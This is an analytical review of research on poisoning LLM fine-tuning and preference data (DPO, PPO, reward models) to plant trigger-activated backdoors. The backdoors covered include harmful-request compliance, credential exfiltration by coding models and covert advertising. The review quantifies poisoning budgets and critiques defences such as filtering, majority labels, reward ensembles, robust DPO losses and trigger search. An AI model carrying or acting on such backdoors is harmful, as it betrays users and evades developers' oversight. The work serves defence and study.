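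### Poisoned demonstrations and poisoned preferences

Sanderson and colleagues carried out the most direct study of poison across fine-tuning and preference training, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). The attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests that contain an ordinary-looking phrase. In the fine-tuning demonstrations, the attacker adds the phrase to a harmful request and replaces the refusal with a compliant answer. In the preference data, drawn from Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the attacker adds the phrase and flips the label.

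In the fine-tuning attack, poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90% on triggered prompts and near zero on others. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the triggered rate close to zero in every model, so someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that the poisoned examples were harmless.

That conclusion fails if the attacker also reaches the preference data. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO.

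| Poisoned demonstrations (share of refusal examples) | Poisoned pairs (share of DPO data) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the attacks by adding the two percentages, so they treat 0.5% plus 1% as the same amount of poison as 1.5% in the preference data alone. By that measure, splitting the poison works better than concentrating it, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. If DPO used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned records and the preference-only attack about 640. Counted in records, splitting therefore has a larger advantage, at least for an attacker who can reach both datasets.

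With the same correction, the 2% plus 0.5% budget is about 300 records, which makes it smaller than the budget it is compared with, not greater as Sanderson and colleagues describe it. It also achieved less. Most of the difference in records is in preference pairs.

They loosely call the effect of the two poisons additive. Poisoned demonstrations followed by clean DPO had a 0% success rate, so if the effects were additive, combining the two poisons would do no better than poisoning the preferences alone. Poisoned demonstrations help the attack only when some of the preference data are poisoned too. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is only 18 of the 250 test prompts, though the split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in training.

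For the 100% figure, Sanderson and colleagues counted a response as a success if it agreed to the request, even if it gave no harmful detail. This may partly explain why 1.5% was enough in their study, while Pathmanathan and colleagues, who graded how harmful the answers were, needed to poison about 4–5% of pairs, chosen at random. To measure harmfulness, Sanderson and colleagues also scored the responses with a clean reward model. By that measure too, the responses became more harmful as either kind of poisoning increased.

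PPO was harder to attack. Poisoning only the demonstrations, or only 5% of the reward model's pairs, had almost no effect. Poisoning 2% of the refusal demonstrations together with 5% of the reward pairs sharply raised the success rate in the larger models. With the same poisoned reward model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations, or about 23, was enough to make Llama's triggered responses clearly worse than its untriggered ones.

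### Why PPO needed both

The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Poisoned demonstrations change the reference probability, and poisoned preference labels change the reward r.

Suppose a model can either comply with a triggered request or refuse it. It complies 0.1% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 90% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. A clean reward model scores compliance 2 below refusal, and a partly poisoned one scores it 1 above. These numbers are invented, but β = 0.3 is the value Sanderson and colleagues used for PPO. The optimum is as follows.

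| Demonstrations | Reward labels | Compliance before PPO | Reward margin for complying | Compliance at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.1% | −2 | 0.0001% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 90% | −2 | 1.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.1% | +1 | 2.7% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 90% | +1 | 99.6% |

A clean reward divides the odds of compliance by about 786, which lowers a 90% chance of compliance to about 1%. The poisoned reward multiplies the odds by 28, so a compliant response that starts with a probability of one in a thousand only reaches about 3%.

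A more thoroughly poisoned reward model could make compliance common at the optimum even after clean fine-tuning. A real PPO run would probably stop before reaching that optimum, because it must sample harmful answers before it can reinforce them. Per unit of reward margin, the initial gradient towards compliance is about 90 times larger when the model starts with a 90% compliance rate than when it starts with a 0.1% rate.

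DPO's optimum depends on the same two quantities, but DPO trains directly on the harmful answers marked as chosen in the dataset, while PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only after the policy generates one. This explains why poisoned preferences alone were enough for DPO but not for PPO.

### A clean stage in between

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments can't establish this, because in the successful attacks the poisoned preference stage replaced the clean one. The backdoor never went through clean preference training before the attacker reinforced it.

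Their three-stage experiments, which trained Llama with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, are a better test. They poisoned 5% of the reward model's pairs in every run. When they also poisoned the SFT demonstrations but left the DPO data clean, the backdoor largely disappeared during DPO, and the poisoned reward could not restore it. When they poisoned the DPO pairs instead, the backdoor persisted into PPO, and triggered responses scored clearly worse late in training. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern.

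The formula also accounts for this, because the reference policy for PPO is now the model produced by DPO. Clean DPO makes compliance unlikely again, so PPO starts from roughly the same place as if the demonstrations had been clean. Some trace of the backdoor may remain in the network, but in these runs it was too weak for a 5% poisoned reward to restore the backdoor. The evidence is limited to reward scores and includes no attack success rates, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

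### Two attackers with different triggers

The attacks described so far use the same trigger at every stage, as a single attacker would. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who don't know about each other and choose different triggers. One poisoned 1% of Llama's refusal demonstrations, while the other poisoned either 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the reward model's pairs.

In the DPO version, a clean reward model gave responses to prompts without a trigger an average score of 1.14. The demonstration trigger lowered the average to 0.44, and the DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores were similar to those with the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, the demonstration trigger had no measurable effect, and the reward trigger had almost none.

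Two independent attackers did not help each other much, because the poisoned demonstrations made harmful answers more likely after one phrase while the poisoned preference labels rewarded them after another. The strong combined attacks require one attacker, or two who agree on a trigger, to poison both datasets. This is easy when a developer uses the same public dataset for demonstrations and preferences, as in the Best-of-Venom experiments.

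### Two conflicts in the evidence

Sanderson and colleagues give conflicting information about Qwen3 1.7B. In the text, they describe it as entirely resistant to the combined attack under PPO, and its triggered and untriggered responses received nearly the same scores even with 10% of the reward pairs poisoned. But they also present a set of charts in which the same attack succeeds, and the caption names Qwen3 1.7B as the model.

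The caption is probably wrong for the PPO charts, which may come from Llama. The same figure contains the DPO results, which do belong to Qwen3 1.7B, and a separate Llama chart shows the same pattern under PPO, with harmful responses only when both datasets are poisoned. That separate chart supports the conclusion that PPO needs both kinds of poison, whichever model the disputed charts show. The claim that a model must be large enough for the attack to work depends on which model they show, and rests on a single small model in any case.

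The other conflict is with Rando and Tramèr, who planted a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the preference pairs. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data, but they say in a footnote, without figures, that the attack also works when those data are clean. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect at the same 5% when the demonstrations were clean.

Both findings could be right. Sanderson and colleagues included 4,500 refusal examples in their fine-tuning data, so their clean models should rarely comply with a harmful request. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, some of which Zhang and colleagues filtered out as unsafe. A model trained on those preferred responses probably produces more harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr also used a different measure, average reward, which can fall before most responses become compliant.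 Running both kinds of clean fine-tuning in one pipeline would settle the question.

### Backdoors that clean training leaves behind

Clean DPO does not always work as well as it did for Sanderson and colleagues. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a Qwen 3B model, then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

 The attack success rate fell, but in *Thought-Transfer* it stayed above 50%, and the model's ordinary benchmark scores fell as well.

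Hu and colleagues found almost no decline in the attack's success rate. Besides the rare string, they tested a family of ordinary-looking file paths as a trigger that could occur naturally. For the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% of its pretraining text poisoned, the success rate was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The final rate was 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, although all three were trained on the same poisoned documents.

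In these rates, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. A rate of 92.7% is compatible with an average chance of about 8% per attempt, so it does not mean that the trigger usually works on a single attempt, although an attacker may need only one success.

The DPO stage used Anthropic's safety preferences, the same source that Sanderson and colleagues used. In their experiment, the pairs directly opposed the planted behaviour, which was complying with harmful requests, but in this one the pairs had nothing to do with running commands. This fits the pattern in the gibberish and German experiments, where clean training worked best when it addressed the planted behaviour.

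Zhan and colleagues studied the case where a developer downloads a model that already contains a backdoor and trains it to repair software. The trigger makes the model send private credentials to an outside server. Clean SFT on software tasks removed much of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed very little of it.

| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
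|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one percentage point is not meaningful. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but six extra prompts are weak evidence of a real increase.

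Reinforcement learning can discourage only what the policy does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model never sends the credentials, and there is nothing to penalise. Clean PPO removed the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, although by the same reasoning it should have had trouble doing so. One untested explanation is that the training prompts were harmful requests, so any compliant answers the model sampled without the trigger would have earned a low reward.

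A low success rate after clean training also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. Part of a backdoor may remain even after a defender has found it and tried to remove it.

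## Detecting and limiting poisoned preferences

Removing a backdoor from a finished model is unreliable, so developers have good reason to catch poisoned data earlier or limit its effect. Many defences work only if poisoned records look unusual or honest records outnumber them. Attackers can undermine the first condition by writing responses carefully and the second by using a trigger.

### Filtering the data

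A filter discards suspicious records before training. It might look for odd text or labels that seem false, but the advertising pairs in Best-of-Venom showed little of either. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how closely the poisoned responses resembled the originals and concluded that anomaly detection or clustering could not easily remove the pairs.

They did not run such a filter, but they did compare how often each token appears in different groups of responses, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. On the SHP dataset, this divergence was 0.108 between preferred and rejected responses and 0.319 between preferred and poisoned responses. Someone comparing whole batches of data might therefore notice a change that is invisible in any single pair.

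The labels were plausible too. The table shows how often a clean reward model agreed with each kind of label on test pairs.

| Pair, with the chosen response first | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferred and rejected responses | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Mention in the wanted tone, originally rejected response | 57.7% | 79.9% |
| Mention in the wanted tone, mention in the opposite tone | 49.7% | 49.3% |
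| Originally rejected response, mention in the opposite tone | 42.3% | 20.1% |

If a developer discards every SHP pair whose label disagrees with the clean reward model's ranking, about 27% of the ordinary pairs are removed but only 20% of the pairs in the second row, so about 1,600 of the attacker's 2,000 remain. The attacker's labels mostly survive because a good answer with an advertisement added is often still better than a bad answer, so the labels are not really false.

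The same filter would remove most of the pairs in the last row, which train the reward model to distinguish tone. When Baumgärtner and colleagues trained on SHP without any opposite-tone pairs, the reward model scored the attacker's text higher 98.1% of the time, compared with 89.8% when those pairs were included. The filter could therefore make the advertising cruder without reducing how often it appears.

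Checks designed for this particular attack would probably have done better. Each prompt appears only once in the HH-RLHF training set, and the attacker reused existing prompts, so a search for repeated prompts should have found the additions. Counting names would probably have helped too, because the target's name appeared in all 2,000 injected pairs, which made up over 4% of the enlarged dataset. But an attacker who expected these checks could avoid repeating prompts, and counting names wouldn't catch a planted attitude or writing style.

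Baumgärtner and colleagues also tried a smaller reward model, which might have been less able to learn a pattern present in only a small share of the data. On HH-RLHF, the preference for negative mentions fell from 80.4% to 53.8%, but the preference for positive ones fell only from 95.2% to 93.4%. On SHP, the average did not fall.

### Separate sources for rewards and demonstrations

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the demonstrations. An attacker who can poison only one of the two datasets can then make the policy write the planted text often or make the reward model favour it, but not both.

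The evidence for this defence is indirect because it comes from reranking existing responses, not from training new policies. The defence also depends on the clean reward model giving lower scores to responses that contain the planted text. On SHP, the model usually scored the attacker's response above the original, so a developer could not rely on it to remove the mentions.

Separating the two sources fails if the same person contributes to both, or if both copied the same public dataset. It also does little to protect DPO if an attacker can poison the preference data, since poisoned pairs alone were enough to plant a jailbreak backdoor. A clean second dataset can weaken a backdoor from the first, but mainly when the clean data covers the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues recommend security audits of the whole training pipeline because the combined attack looked harmless when each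 stage was tested alone.

### Different people for prompts and rankings

The attack by Rando and Tramèr requires one annotator who both writes prompts and ranks responses. If the developer gives these jobs to different people, neither can carry out the attack alone, because only the writer can add a trigger and only the ranker can falsify the label.

Two people could still work together, but if 40 people rank responses and the developer assigns prompts to them at random, a single accomplice would see only 2.5% of the triggered prompts. Honest annotators would label the other 97.5%, and the reward model would learn from those labels that the trigger makes no difference.

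This protection fails when the trigger occurs naturally, like RankPoison's common opening word or the angry tone in Dutta and colleagues' experiments. A ranker can then wait for suitable prompts without needing an accomplice to write them. The jobs also aren't split in a public dataset whose contributors supply complete records, or among chatbot users, who write the prompt and rate the answer themselves.

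### Repeated labels

Another option is to collect three labels for each pair and keep the majority label. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair is equally hard and annotators err independently, each annotator gives the more common answer 83.6% of the time, because 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726.

Suppose one of the three labellers is an attacker who always gives the less common answer. That answer wins the majority vote only if at least one of the two honest labellers also gives it, which happens 1 − 0.836² = 30% of the time. If the attacker supplied the only label for each pair, the less common answer would win every time. Most labels on the attacker's triggered prompts would therefore be correct again, although the developer would pay for three times as many labels.

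A cheaper version is to collect second labels for only a sample of each worker's pairs and look for workers whose labels others often contradict. The next table applies the same assumptions to one worker who supplies 1,700 of the 42,500 labels (4%).

| Labels the worker falsifies | Share of the worker's labels | Agreement with a second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72.6% |
| 212 | 12.5% | 65.6% |
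| 640 | 37.6% | 51.4% |

Poisoning 212 pairs corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model but not their policy, while poisoning about 640 gave the attack a high success rate under DPO in one of Sanderson and colleagues' models. If a developer has 200 of each worker's pairs labeled a second time, the measured agreement has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If one worker falsified all the labels, the developer would easily notice 640 false labels, but a worker with 212 would look much like an honest person with unusual tastes.

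Majority votes can also override honest minorities, such as the low-income students in the college-admissions example. They also do not help against pairs like those in Best-of-Venom, where honest annotators might often agree with the attacker's label.

### Several reward models

A developer can divide the preference data into parts, train a reward model on each, and combine their margins. The way they are combined matters. Suppose four clean models score a harmful response 2 below a safe one, and one poisoned model scores it 10 above. The average margin is +0.4, so a single poisoned model overturns the other four. The median is still −2. (Medians of raw scores would mean little, because each model has its own arbitrary zero point for each prompt.)

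The median reward protects the policy only while most of the reward models are clean. If the developer keeps each annotator's labels together in one part of the data, a single dishonest annotator can corrupt only one model. If the developer shuffles the data first, every part has about the same poisoning rate, and all the models may make the same mistake.

Shuffling might still help a little, because spreading 212 poisoned pairs over five parts leaves about 42 in each, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share when the trigger is rare. But those results come from pretraining and fine-tuning, not reward modeling, and each reward model would have only a fifth of the unpoisoned data. Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all trained policies against a single reward model, so their experiments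 do not show how well an ensemble would resist the same attacks.

### Correcting the loss for random errors

Some researchers leave false labels in the dataset and change the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with the same probability ε, which is below one half and known to the developer. Let ℓ(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and ℓ(rejected, chosen) the loss with the label reversed. Their corrected loss is

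[(1 − ε) · ℓ(chosen, rejected) − ε · ℓ(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, write ℓ₊ for the loss with the true label and ℓ₋ for the loss with the false one. The developer sees the true label with probability 1 − ε, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − ε)ℓ₊ − εℓ₋] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is false, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ change places. The expected value is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ₊ − εℓ₋] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ₋ − εℓ₊]} / (1 − 2ε).

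The two terms with ℓ₋ cancel. The coefficients of ℓ₊ add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the whole expression equals ℓ₊. On average, the developer minimises the same loss as with clean labels.

The correction subtracts the expected effect of the flips. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, instead adds the reversed loss with weight ε, which makes the model less confident in every label. In the running example (a 70/30 reference policy and β = 0.5), flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers the share of comparisons that A wins from 80% to 74%.

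| Labels and loss | Fitted preference for A | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 80% | 97.4% |
| 10% flipped, ordinary loss | 74% | 95.0% |
| 10% flipped, conservative loss | 69.2% | 92.2% |
| 10% flipped, corrected loss | 80% | 97.4% |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a log-linear policy and data with good coverage, the estimation error is at most on the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of policy parameters, n is the number of preference pairs, and ε is the noise rate. Noise of 10% raises this bound by a factor of 1.25. Noise of 40% raises it fivefold, so the developer would need 25 times as many pairs to return it to its noise-free level.

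Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with noisy labels. They report that it withstood the noise better than ordinary DPO and conservative DPO. The same correction works for a reward model's loss.

In practice, nobody knows ε exactly, so the researchers suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Most pairs also have only one label, and for such a pair the subtracted term grows without limit as the margin grows, so the corrected loss can decrease without limit. With ε = 0.1, the weight on a pair's gradient never drops below 0.125, whereas under ordinary DPO it approaches zero. A developer would need to stop training early or restrict the policy in some other way.

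### Why a trigger breaks the correction

The cancellation works only if labels are flipped at the same rate on all prompts, but a backdoor flips nearly every label on triggered prompts and none on the others.

In the earlier ten-label attack, the flip rate is 9 in 110, or 8.2%, overall but 90% on triggered prompts. A developer who measured the overall rate exactly and used it in the corrected loss would get the following result.

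| Prompts | Observed preference for A | Preference after correction | A's share, ordinary loss | A's share, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 80% | 85.9% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| With the trigger | 10% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The correction strengthens the backdoor. Nine of the ten labels were flipped, so it treats the one honest label as probable noise and subtracts most of its effect. On ordinary prompts, where no labels were flipped, it exaggerates the annotators' real preference.

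Using ε = 0.9 on the triggered prompts alone would recover the honest preference exactly. But this value is outside the range the theory allows, and the developer would need to know which prompts contain the trigger. A developer who knew that could delete those prompts instead. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem either, because few of the held-out pairs contain the trigger and their labels may be false too.

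### Guarantees against deliberate corruption

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes an attacker can corrupt a share ε of the pairs by flipping labels or altering the features of what the annotators compared. Its method first finds a confidence set, the reward functions that remain plausible given the possible corruption. It then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function in that set.

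For example, suppose response A's reward lies between 0.8 and 1.2, while B's lies between −1 and 3.5. B has the higher midpoint, but the method would rank A higher because A's worst case is better. This makes the policy less likely to learn to produce responses whose high scores rest on little trustworthy data.

The paper proves guarantees that depend on how well the data cover the behaviour in question. A rare trigger is close to the worst case, because the attacker supplies all the data on triggered prompts even though ε is small overall. A guarantee that covers only average performance can also hold while the policy fails on every triggered prompt, as long as those prompts are rare.

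In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They use the earlier result that, with a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by βΔψ. The size of this shift is the same whichever response is labelled as preferred, so a developer can calculate it for every pair without knowing which labels are false.

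Trim-K removes the K pairs whose labels could shift the gradient most, then runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the number of flipped labels, but if K is too high, training loses more honest data than necessary.

For N pairs and any choice of up to K flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient under Trim-K differs from the clean gradient by at most

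(bias from removing honest data) + K · δ / (N − K),

where δ is the largest possible shift from any remaining pair. Under further assumptions, including that training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the trained policy can drift from the one that clean data would produce.

The first term weakens the guarantee considerably. A developer can't measure the bias without clean labels, so the paper gives an upper limit of (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K removed shifts. But with no defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N. So the guarantee a developer can calculate is never better than the equivalent one for ordinary DPO. Trimming can still help in practice, when the removed pairs pull the policy in much the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues note that the result doesn't rank the methods.

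The main experiments use 160,000 training pairs from SHP, with features from a small sentence-embedding model. The attacker flips 30% of the labels, which is meant as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The metric is KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better.

| Attack | Without trimming | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-impact pairs | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
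| Aims at a chosen target policy | 0.1296 | 0.1232 | 0.1176 |

In the second row, the versions with and without trimming both have an extra penalty on departing from the reference weights. The improvement in the first row is large because the attacker flips the kind of pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduces the divergence by only 9.3%.

In further tests on three datasets, the penalised versions beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This matters most at the rates the poisoning studies mostly involve, which are 5% or less. Trim-K also doesn't directly address backdoors, because it is designed for an attacker who can only flip labels on existing pairs and cannot add a trigger to a prompt. The work is limited to log-linear policies, apart from preliminary tests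 on small nonlinear ones.

### Searching a trained model for triggers

If poisoned data has already entered training, a developer can try to find the trigger in the finished model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this. The organisers used RLHF to train five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a different trigger. They poisoned 25% of the harmlessness pairs to make sure every backdoor was strong.

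For each model, contestants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, would make the model's answers as harmful as possible. They could use a clean reward model to measure progress. The organisers tested each string on about 2,300 private questions and added up the five models' average rewards. A lower total means more harmful answers.

| String added to the questions | Total reward |
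|---|---|
| Real triggers | −37.7 |
| First-placed team | −33.4 |
| Second-placed team | −29.7 |
| Third-placed team | −20.4 |
| Random strings (on separate validation questions) | 4.2 |
| Nothing | 12.0 |

The winners' triggers caused 91% of the drop that the real triggers did. The second-placed team found one trigger exactly and another except for a single character, with some help from the organisers' hints about what the triggers looked like. But four of the 12 entries scored 4.0 or higher, about the same as random strings.

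The top two teams relied on comparing the models with one another. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear often, so the embeddings of a trigger's tokens should have changed more in the model trained on that trigger than in the other four. For four of the models, the winning team's comparison reduced 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. For a five-token string, that cuts the number of possible sequences from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion.

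Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender would rarely have several models trained from the same base with different poison. A developer would normally have the model from before training, but training on clean examples also changes the embeddings. The third-placed team, which did not compare embeddings, found effective strings for four models but failed on the fifth, where its string left the average reward at 0.3, compared with −7.5 for the real trigger.

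A successful search also does not prove that someone planted a trigger. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger but produced more harmful answers. Random strings alone lowered another model's average reward from 2.78 to −0.50. The contest included no unpoisoned model, so its results can't show how often the same search would raise a false alarm.

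The contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did and roughly how long the trigger was, while a developer might know none of this. The poisoning rate was five times the level at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor first appeared in the policy, and weaker poisoning would probably change the embeddings less. A trigger based on tone or subject would also have no fixed string to find.

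### Automatic checks instead of learned rewards

On tasks where a program can score the answers, developers can do without preference labels and so avoid false ones. Sanderson and colleagues make this argument about group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They consider this stage of training essentially robust to preference poisoning if a fixed rule provides the scores, because no outsider's preferences enter it.

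The protection comes from the rule, not from GRPO, which can also use scores from a learned reward model. Sanderson and colleagues also mention that the protection may not hold in decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate the responses and can poison the process through them. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in centralised training, backdoors can enter through the training data when rewards are checked automatically.

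Automatic checks also cover only part of what developers want from an assistant, and DeepSeek and Qwen kept learned rewards for general conversation. Most behaviours planted in the preference-poisoning studies, such as complying with harmful requests or praising a company, belong to general conversation, where developers still rely on someone's judgement of which response is better.
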